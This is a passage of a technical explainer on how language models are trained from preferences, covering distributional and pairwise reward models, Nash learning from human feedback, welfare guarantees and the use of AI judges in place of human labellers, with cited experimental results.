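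The improvement came from using the first percentile of the learned distribution as the score, which lowered accuracy on helpfulness by up to two percentage points. With the mean as the score, both new reward models chose the harmful response more often than the ordinary reward model did. Using the first percentile suits safety, where a response that some people consider dangerous is worth avoiding, but on a matter of taste or politics it would penalise any response that divides people. The researchers tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a policy with them.

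### Asking each person for more

Developers can also learn more by having each person judge more than one pair. Suppose people split evenly between a formal and an informal response. With one choice per person, developers cannot tell whether everyone is indifferent or half strongly prefer each style. If each person judges two such pairs, indifferent people will choose the same style twice only half the time, while people with strong preferences will do so almost every time.

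Halpern and colleagues describe two studies showing that two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences are distributed across the population, provided that people's utilities are weighted sums of known features and some mild structural conditions hold. Developers can then choose a rule for combining those preferences. For example, they could prefer a response worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest, although both average 2. A third study obtained a similar result by asking people to choose the best of three responses.

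The extra comparisons help only if the method takes into account that the same person made them. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF when each person makes two or more comparisons, because ordinary fitting pools all the comparisons. Adding an anonymous identifier for each annotator to a preference dataset would therefore be easy and useful. But even in theory, identifying the distribution of preferences requires unlimited data, so a real dataset with two choices per person could still give a poor estimate.

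Response times can also add information, as in the earlier task with bars. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, that infers a new person's reward from a few of their choices without further training. They prove that if it is given only which response won, its predictions for some people stay wrong however many choices it receives. Adding response times removes this error in their theory, and it made the predictions substantially more robust in experiments on simulated and real human decisions.

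The negative result is about a simplified one-layer network that applies the same linear transformation to everyone's choices. Under the same assumptions, logistic regression would still recover one person's reward from enough of that person's choices. Pooled data is harder because we do not know which choices came from the same person.

### Scores for groups and individuals

If developers know who made each choice, they don't have to use one score for everyone. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual approach is to group annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices, then fit a separate reward model to each group. Four researchers who worked on the survey proposed an alternative in 2025 that doesn't require grouping annotators. It fits a small set of weighted reward models so that together they reproduce the observed share of people who prefer each response.

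In the example with A, B and C, one reward model with a weight of 55% could rank the responses A, B, C, and another with a weight of 45% could rank them B, C, A. Together they reproduce all three preference rates exactly, which no single set of BTL scores can do. A developer could train a policy on each reward model and pick between the policies at random with the same weights, giving A 55% of the time and B 45%. The developer could also show users both responses, or let them choose the policy that suits them.

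Fitting a separate reward model to each person would require far too much data from them. Instead, developers can learn a few reward components from everyone's choices and estimate only how much each person values each component. A handful of choices may then be enough to adapt the reward to a new user, if the shared components describe that user's preferences.

Fitting a separate reward to each person's choices could solve the Pell Grant problem, because low-income students would get the information they need without everyone else seeing it. But such a reward can also favour answers that confirm the person's opinions. Halpern and colleagues cite calls to limit personalisation because it may narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already believe.

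## What can replace a single score?

A pairwise preference model reads a prompt and two responses together and returns the probability that people prefer the first. It doesn't have to score each response separately, so it can represent the two-thirds cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability two thirds. No set of single scores can produce all three probabilities.

The simplest version is a language model with suitable instructions. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, told a language model that it was an expert rater of summaries, showed it a text with two summaries, and asked it to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. They expect such a model to depend less on the mix of comparisons in the data. With unlimited data, its prediction for A against B is the share of people who prefer A, however often other pairs appear in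 the data. By contrast, the scores fitted to the two-thirds cycle changed order when some pairs were more common than others.

A model that reads both responses at once has two drawbacks. Its prediction can depend on their order, so it might predict a 70% chance that response A wins when A comes first and 60% when A comes second. Averaging the two predictions removes the inconsistency but doubles the computation. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of responses. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 readings, or 240 in both orders, while a reward model that scores each response separately needs only 16.

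### The general preference model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both drawbacks. Their general preference model reads each response separately, as a reward model does, but returns a short list of numbers (an embedding) instead of one score. In the smallest version, response $y$ gets two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and response $y'$ gets $a'$ and $b'$. The model then computes the log odds as

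$$\ln \frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)} = a\,b' - b\,a'.$$

Swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the product (it is antisymmetric), so the two probabilities add up to 1. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the right side becomes $a - a'$, which is the BTL model with $a$ as the score.

When $b$ can vary, the model can represent cycles. If we plot each response as a point with coordinates $a$ and $b$, the log odds between two responses depend on the angle between their points as seen from the origin. Three points spaced evenly around a circle centered on the origin therefore form a cycle. For the two-thirds cycle, A could be at (0.89, 0), B at (−0.45, 0.77) and C at (−0.45, −0.77). The log odds of B over C are then $(-0.45)(-0.77) - (0.77)(-0.45) \approx 0.69$, or $\ln 2$, and the other two steps give the same value apart from rounding.

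Longer lists contain several such pairs of numbers, and the model adds up their contributions with weights that depend on the prompt. Style could therefore count for more in a poem than in a proof. Zhang and colleagues prove that lists of $2k$ numbers can reproduce any pattern of preferences among $k$ responses. The network still reads each response only once, and each comparison takes a few multiplications.

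The model correctly predicted every choice in four artificial datasets built around cycles of criteria, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. BTL reward models were right 50% to 63% of the time. Scores can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so these models could not have exceeded 67%. The test used responses from the training data in new pairs, so it shows that the model can represent cycles but not whether it can predict them for unfamiliar text.

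On RewardBench, the general preference model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. These are the best results from several list lengths. With the larger model, ordinary chat improved by five points, while safety and reasoning fell slightly. RewardBench compares only two responses to each prompt, so its labels cannot form a cycle and a single score could fit them all. The improvement must therefore come from something other than the ability to represent cycles, perhaps because longer lists make the differences between responses easier to learn.

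### Training as a game

A pairwise model can only compare one response with another, so training a policy with it requires an opponent. IPO uses the responses in the comparison data as a fixed opponent, but a win rate against a fixed opponent is still a single score for each response. In the two-thirds cycle, if the opponent always gives B, the best policy always gives A, even though most people prefer C to A.

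Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy beats. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. The goal is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose policy produces the preferred response wins. When both choose $\pi^*$, neither can improve its chances by switching alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. Because the players have the same options, each wins half the time, so any other policy wins at most half the time against $\pi^*$.

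In the two-thirds cycle, suppose a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. An opponent that always gives A wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{3}c = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}(b - c),$$

so it gains an advantage unless $b \le c$. In the same way, an opponent that always gives B gains an advantage unless $c \le a$, and one that always gives C does so unless $a \le b$. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal. The answer is therefore an even mixture, one third each.

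If the cycle is uneven, each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Suppose A still beats B two times in three, but B beats C and C beats A only 60% of the time. The equilibrium gives A and B 27% each and C 45%. A reward model would give A the highest score, and training without a KL penalty would always produce A, although 60% of people prefer C to A.

Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures reflect diverse preferences better than a single winner does. When a cycle is nearly even, a slight change in the population can change which response scores highest, while the equilibrium shares shift only gradually. A KL penalty also makes that change gradual in ordinary RLHF. In the game, developers usually apply the penalty to both players, which guarantees exactly one equilibrium.

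### Maximal lotteries

For one prompt with a fixed set of responses and no KL penalty, the Nash policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a random choice among candidates that no other random choice beats on average. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and credit Peter Fishburn with developing it.

If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always selects it. In the earlier example, 55% of people ranked the responses A, B, C and 45% ranked them B, C, A. Fitted scores put B first as a compromise, but the equilibrium policy always gives A, the last choice of the 45%. The policy mixes responses only when none beats all the others, so Nash learning doesn't generally protect minorities.

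Maximal lotteries handle exact copies better than fitted scores do. Adding a second copy of C to the two-thirds cycle splits C's one-third share between the copies and leaves the shares of A and B the same. Close copies can still change the lottery abruptly. If 51% of people prefer a lightly edited C to the original, and the two do equally well against A and B, the edited version takes the original's whole share. This matters little when the two versions have the same meaning.

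### Approaching the equilibrium by self-play

When only a few responses are possible, a developer can compute the equilibrium directly. A language model has far too many, so it has to learn by self-play, in which the policy competes against versions of itself. At each step, the policy and an opponent each write a response, and the preference model's probability that the policy's response wins replaces the reward.

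Training a policy to beat its current opponent can make it cycle among responses. Suppose the policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Against this policy, C wins 62% of the time, A 50% and B 38%, so training makes C more common. Once C dominates, B has the advantage, and after that A does. With many standard methods, only the average of all past policies is guaranteed to approach the equilibrium. Using that average would require storing many copies of a large language model.

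Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by pulling the opponent towards the reference model. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\beta$, each update has two parts:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1 - \eta\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}.$$

The first part forms the opponent, a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The second part raises the probability of responses that do well against that opponent. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ after $T$ updates. At $\beta = 0.1$, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. The proof assumes exact win rates and a policy that can give any response any probability, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will converge.

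Other methods resemble the direct losses. IPO becomes a form of self-play when both responses in each comparison come from the current policy, as in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), or DNO, starts from a response's win rate against the current policy. In theory, each round multiplies the response's probability by an exponential of this win rate, and the average of the resulting policies approaches the equilibrium.

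Researchers have since tried to make training steadier and extend it to other kinds of models. Raheja and Pochhi describe EGPO, a method whose latest policy also converges to the equilibrium. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash training to image generators, with a second KL penalty that keeps each new model close to the previous one. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses how to explore new responses when comparisons are collected during training.

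### Measured gains

In Munos and colleagues' experiments on summarising online posts, performance depended heavily on the opponent used in training. The language model PaLM 2 Large compared each trained policy's summaries with those of an RLHF policy. A policy trained against the fixed starting model won 15% of comparisons, and one trained against itself won 49%. The best policy, trained against an opponent that gave the starting model a weight of one eighth, won 60%. Munos and colleagues do not claim that this proves Nash learning is better, because the two approaches used different learned models and the settings were not closely tuned.

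Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of dropping the single score. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy by self-play, sometimes with a BTL reward model supplying the preferences and sometimes with their general preference model. They used two algorithms, SPPO, which rewards a response's average probability of winning, and their own GPO, which rewards its average log odds. AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test, then compared the policies' responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. It reports both a raw win rate and one with a statistical adjustment for length. The results after three rounds were:

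| Size of preference model and algorithm | Raw win rate, BTL | Raw win rate, general model | Length-adjusted, BTL | Length-adjusted, general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

The general preference model had the higher raw win rate in every case but the lower adjusted win rate. The policies trained with it also wrote longer responses, so length may account for much of its apparent advantage.

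Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented the practical version of DNO, using experiments they had run in 2024. In each round, the policy writes five responses to a prompt, and GPT-4o rates them from 0 to 6 alongside a response of its own. Pairs with a large enough difference in rating then go into the DPO loss. These are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o:

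| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, one round | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, three rounds | 45.3% | 18.4% |

These gains are large, but they come from single runs in which GPT-4o was teacher, opponent and judge, and language models tend to favour text that resembles their own. With Llama 3.1 70B as the rater instead, the smaller Llama model reached 40.1%. Responses also became much longer, with Mistral's average growing from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. In separate runs, removing GPT-4o's responses from the candidates lowered Llama's result from 43.9% to 37.0%, so much of the benefit may have come from learning from a stronger model.

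The practical version also abandons the feature that motivated the game, which was the ability to represent cyclic preferences. Each response gets a single rating, so the pairs from one round of ratings on a prompt cannot form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test intransitive preferences. Their results support repeated training on fresh responses, which also helps ordinary reward models, but provide little evidence about whether representing cycles is useful.

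### The welfare guarantee

The strongest theoretical argument for Nash learning is its guarantee on people's average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method with one comparison per person can have a lower worst-case distortion (the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method achieves) than the Nash policy. At $\kappa = 5$, where $\kappa$ again measures how reliably people choose what they value more, the Nash policy achieves at least 39% of the best possible average, while the guarantee for fitted rewards without a KL limit is about 16%.

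The proof uses the fact that the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. For a person who follows the BTL model and values the two responses at $u$ and $v$, both between 0 and 1, the logistic curve satisfies

$$\sigma\big(\kappa(u - v)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \kappa\,(L u - \ell v), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\kappa}.$$

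Let $u$ be the utility of the Nash policy's response and $v$ the utility of the best policy's response. Averaged over people and responses, the left side is at least zero, so the right side is too. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash policy's, and $L/\ell$ equals the lower limit for all methods.

The guarantee holds for any reference model, any KL limit and almost any way of choosing pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of being compared. With a KL penalty, it applies only against policies that stay at least as close to the reference model as the Nash policy does. It also requires unlimited comparisons, a policy that can take any form and an exact equilibrium. Assuming that each person follows the BTL model rules out cycles in any one person's preferences, but majority preferences can still form cycles.

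The exponential growth in distortion that Gölz and colleagues found for RLHF under a KL limit requires annotators to compare responses very different from those the reference model usually writes. They left open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses match the model's usual output. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study this mismatch, and a version of RLHF that limits the size of rewards, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. They reach a more favourable verdict on RLHF. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

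### Costs and objections

Game-based training needs new responses and new judgements throughout. Tsai and colleagues used roughly 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four graphics processors to run three rounds of DNO on about 64,000 prompts. RLHF with a fixed reward model also generates new responses, but the reward model can score each one separately. DPO on a fixed dataset needs neither new responses nor new judgements.

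Some developers may also object to random answers. When majority preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium policy varies its answer to the same question. Chatbots already sample their words at random, and this variation hardly matters for a poem, but users could reasonably expect consistent advice on medicine or law. A developer can settle on one answer, but in a cycle a majority will always prefer some other answer.

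Counting wins also ignores how much better the winning response is. Suppose one policy always writes responses with a score of 1, while another writes responses that score 10 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average score, 3 against 1, but if people follow the BTL model exactly, the first wins 51% of comparisons between them. Munos and colleagues treat such disagreements as a flaw in maximising the score. If a score of 10 means that the response prevented a serious harm, they could equally be a flaw in maximising wins. The two goals conflict only when something limits which probabilities the policy can give to responses, since without such limits both would lead it to the highest-scoring response.

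Finally, a correct order of responses may be enough in practice, as Sun and colleagues argue for picking the best of several. If one response beats every other, a developer can find it with any score that ranks it first, without using a game-theoretic method. Fitted scores don't always rank it first, as the 55–45 example shows, but fitting to a reliable majority vote on each pair would correct that case. Only cycles strictly require giving up the single score, and those that Xing found in Arena votes were real but small. Without evidence of larger cycles among responses to individual prompts, a developer would probably gain more from collecting fresh comparisons than from replacing the score.

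## Can AI systems make the comparisons instead of people?

Lambert estimates that a new human preference label costs about \$1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over \$10 per prompt. A label from a leading language model costs less than one cent. Researchers call training on these AI labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

### How a language model makes the choice

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at Anthropic. The researchers gave a language model a conversation, a written principle and two possible replies marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". One principle was to choose the less harmful reply, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. The researchers then took the model's probabilities for (A) and (B) as the next piece of text and rescaled them to add up to 1.

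This produces a soft label, a probability $q$ that A is better, where a human annotator would give a plain win or loss. With $\Delta$ as the reward gap between A and B, the loss for the pair is

$$-q \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - q) \ln \sigma(-\Delta).$$

This is the usual BTL loss, as if a share $q$ of annotators had chosen A and the rest B. It is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$, so a label of 0.8 gives the lowest loss at a gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. With a single human label, the loss keeps falling as the gap in favor of the chosen response grows. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with labels rounded to 0 or 1.

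Larger models chose more accurately when they first reasoned in writing. But they usually named one option at the end of their reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Models trained with these probabilities as labels learned to give more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The target gap between two replies' scores is then at most $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, however much worse one reply is. The limit improved training, but the fitted gaps no longer estimate how often anyone would choose one reply over the other.

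### Constitutional AI and UltraFeedback

The "constitution" was a list of 16 principles that the researchers chose informally. A language model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests using randomly drawn principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revised answers. This model then wrote two replies to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model had written the rest. An AI compared each pair of replies once, using one randomly drawn principle. The researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons and on 135,296 human choices about helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the comparisons.

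Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. It was also almost never evasive about sensitive questions. The test favoured it somewhat, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer replies that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had often rewarded evasion. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers then rewrote some principles, which is much quicker than collecting new human labels.

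In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied AI feedback to general requests and published the data. For each of 63,967 instructions, they drew four models from a pool of 17 and collected one response from each. GPT-4 read the four responses together, scored each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained its scores. The dataset contains about 340,000 pairs derived from these scores. If each response's scores are averaged into one rating, the pairwise labels for an instruction cannot form a cycle.

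A reward model trained only on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback predicted 66.8% of human choices on average across four datasets. Adding human choices from three of those datasets raised the average to 71.0%. On the fourth, which contributed no training data, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The human choices seem to have helped mainly with the kinds of comparison they came from. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) later found that these GPT-4 ratings often conflicted with the scores of a specialised reward model, although such a conflict does not show which is wrong.

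### AI labels compared with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the same pairs of responses, labeled either by people or by Google's PaLM 2 Large. They then used each reward model to train a smaller PaLM 2 model, and people judged the results.

| Measure | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 71% | 73% |
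| Helpful replies preferred to the supervised model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (supervised model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two sets of summaries, each won half the time. PaLM 2 Large matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, slightly above the 73–77% agreement among people in the same dataset. However, Lee and colleagues counted only pairs on which the annotators had been confident, and these are easier to judge. At best, agreement was about 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. Agreement also depended on the model's size, and fell to 62.7% on summaries with the smallest PaLM 2 model. Training on AI and human labels together did no better than training on human labels alone.

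Testing human and synthetic data with equal numbers of labels ignores the difference in price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead gave both kinds of data the same budget. They estimated that a human comparison costs \$1.30 and that a synthetic one, in which language models write the prompt, both responses and the label, costs \$0.01 to \$0.02. For helpfulness, \$1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.

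Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in the first few hundred dollars of spending, and buying more did not help. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the budget reached \$1,000. Human data did little at these budgets, but at \$13,000, enough for 10,000 comparisons, the best human dataset beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summaries, human data scored below the best synthetic result at every budget. Splitting \$13,000 between the two kinds of data generally gave worse results than using the better kind alone.

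The human and AI datasets also differed in their prompts and responses, so these results don't isolate the effect of who made the comparisons. Another language model judged the final responses. It agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other, but this was checked on only 50 comparisons per task. The source of the human data mattered too. All three models scored lower on helpfulness after training on comparisons inferred from votes on Reddit comments.

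AI judges can do no better than guessing on expert questions. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. They turned each scientist's ratings into pairs and tested whether AI systems could predict which hypothesis the scientist preferred. On novelty, a Skywork reward model was right 49% of the time and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research 43%, where guessing gives 50%. A reward model trained on biologists' ratings with a BTL loss and a margin reached 69% in biology. For comparison, reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another on 61% of pairs.

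### Order, length, style and cycles

AI judges have systematic preferences unrelated to quality. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) lists several problems that earlier research found: sensitivity to the order of the responses, a preference for long answers, a preference for the judge's own text, and cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lee and colleagues found that the order effect was strongest in small models. They averaged each judgement over both orders, but this cannot correct a preference for length or a familiar style, because neither depends on the order.

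*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's choices among three models' responses to one instruction violated transitivity. The rate was 4–8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21–23% for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, even after averaging over both orders of each pair of responses. Independent coin flips would form a cycle 25% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models were about equally good. The cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged its choices over all instructions, but the averaged win rates still did not fit the BTL model exactly.

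Averages can also hide a few very inconsistent cases. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four AI judges on eight systems' summaries of 30 documents and found at least one cycle in 33% to 50% of documents. Eight summaries contain 56 sets of three, so one cycle is a small flaw, but for one judge and document, 30% of the sets formed cycles.

Choosing the less harmful reply often means weighing one moral concern against another. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse. It used seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices. In 36 of these sets, the model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking, which would happen in only about one in 400 sets if the choices were random. But reversing the order changed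 the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

When the researchers pooled each model's choices, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For at least three of these four models, the pooled ranking matched none of the model's separate sets of choices. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices would learn this ranking and give no sign of the instability behind it. The models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might have changed their choices.

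### Using people to guide the AI judge

The largest published effort to combine human and AI labels is the Skywork dataset of 40 million pairs. Liu and colleagues began with eight rounds of curation, which produced about one million pairs. In each round, they trained a reward model and looked for pairs that it ordered wrongly or with little confidence. For each of these, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data and sent them to a group of language models for labelling, along with comparable pairs that people had already labelled. This directed human effort to examples that could guide many AI judgements in the areas where the reward model was weakest.

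In a second stage without people, the researchers kept a pair if the current reward model agreed with its label, and had the language models judge the rest again. As a further check, they used a separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

In experiments on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with AI filtering without them. These experiments date from 2025, so stronger language models might now narrow the difference.

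Reversing the labels of pairs that failed the checks and adding those pairs to the training data raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels in public datasets were apparently the wrong way round.

### Judges that reason and written criteria

Some reward models write an evaluation before giving a verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) trains one that still compares pairs. Its developers gathered about 109,000 labelled pairs, had a much larger language model write a structured evaluation of each, and kept only the evaluations whose verdict matched the original label. They trained the reward model to imitate these evaluations, then had it judge each remaining pair eight times. For reinforcement learning, they used 5,000 of the pairs that it had judged correctly two to six times. Recorded pairwise choices therefore still determine which verdicts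 count as correct.

Reasoning helps most where a judge can work out the answer. On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its lowest reasoning setting and 86.2% at its highest. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model, which returns only a score, reached 80.0%. At the highest setting, o3-mini judged every coding pair correctly, compared with 78.6% for the reward model. On knowledge questions, the reward model scored 76.6% and o3-mini 67.5%.

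Other methods replace pairwise choices. Lee and colleagues asked a language model to rate each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained on the same model's pairwise choices. The method also avoids using a reward model, which becomes outdated as the policy changes.

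A rubric breaks the judgement into written criteria for each prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and the rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period. It also includes clear and engaging writing as a criterion. In another example, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for a science question, with weights from 1 to 5 for desirable features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. A judge checks a response against each criterion, and the weighted total can serve as the reward. This method doesn't require comparing responses, but the difference between two rewards now depends on weights that a language model chose, and no longer represents the odds that one response would be chosen over the other.

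The weights can instead come from human choices. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored long answers on nine criteria and used the scores as features in a BTL model fitted to people's preferences. Coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights, and this simple model predicted preferences about as well as leading language models did. Most of the preferences came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, so the weights partly reflect what those communities reward.

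Developers who train a model without human choices may still need people to check the result. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority verdict of four AI judges favoured the trained policy over its starting point in 63.3% of comparisons and the starting point in 13.3%. The human majority favoured the trained policy in 50.7% and the starting point in 8.7%, with many more ties. The human test was small and used non-experts, but it supports the AI judges' overall preference for the trained policy.

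### What developers use now

Human choices now play a narrower role than they did in training InstructGPT. Programs can check answers in mathematics and much of coding, and Lambert describes preference training as mainly a way to improve style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Even in preference training, AI feedback is now a standard source of labels.

According to Lambert, Nvidia has combined human preference data from Scale AI with feedback from language models in its Llama-Nemotron, Nemotron-Cascade and Nemotron Nano 3 work. He also reports that Anthropic still uses constitutional AI, with an updated constitution, and that OpenAI trained reasoning models such as o1 to refer to written policies. Companies that train on written principles may also collect human choices, and we can't tell from Lambert's account how much of the training of Claude or ChatGPT depends on them. He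 describes industry practice as more opaque than the research literature and says that companies often regard their human data as a major technical advantage, which gives them a reason not to publish the details.

He advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human data as a project grows. Nobody has studied whether human data gives developers finer control over a finished product.

### What the score means when a model chooses

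Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as any difference between the judge's choice probabilities and people's. Let $g$ be the share of people who prefer A to B and $\tilde g$ the probability that the AI judge chooses A. With enough AI labels on a single pair, the fitted gap approaches

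$$\ln \frac{\tilde g}{1 - \tilde g} = \ln \frac{g}{1 - g} + b,$$

where $b$ is the judge's bias on that pair. More labels from the same judge reduce random error but leave $b$ unchanged.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A and the judge's bias is 0.2. The table shows the typical error in the estimated gap at Banerjee and colleagues' prices, assuming every label is an independent judgement of this one pair and people's choices are unbiased.

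| Budget | Human labels | Error with human labels | AI labels | Error with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$13 | 10 | 0.65 | about 1,300 | 0.21 |
| \$130 | 100 | 0.20 | about 13,000 | 0.20 |
| \$1,300 | 1,000 | 0.06 | about 130,000 | 0.20 |

For the same money, AI labels reduce error more at first, but the error soon stops falling. A real reward model has to learn about many kinds of difference at once, so human labels would take much longer to catch up. The same pattern could help explain why synthetic data stopped improving the models in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, although the limited variety of the synthetic responses is another possible cause.

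The probability behind the score also means something different with an AI judge. With human labels, a gap between two responses' scores can reflect how many people prefer each one. A single AI judge's choices vary instead with the principle drawn, the order of the responses or the reasoning it happens to write. Bai and colleagues found their judge's probabilities reasonably well calibrated, but they tested them on comparisons where researchers had decided the right answer. A probability of 70% there means that the judge is right about 70% of the time, so it doesn't measure how many people would agree.

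On matters of taste, how often an AI judge chooses a response can differ greatly from the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer A but the judge chooses it 95% of the time, the reward gap is 2.94 instead of 0.41. At $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy would then multiply the odds of A by 19 instead of 1.5. The policy would almost stop giving a response that 40% of people prefer, and the labels would not show that so many people prefer it.

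Using several AI judges can reduce errors that only one of them makes. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines several judges and estimates how reliable each one is. But if all the judges favour longer answers, their agreement makes the shared error look like reliable evidence. Developers need to compare the judges' choices with people's choices to detect this error.
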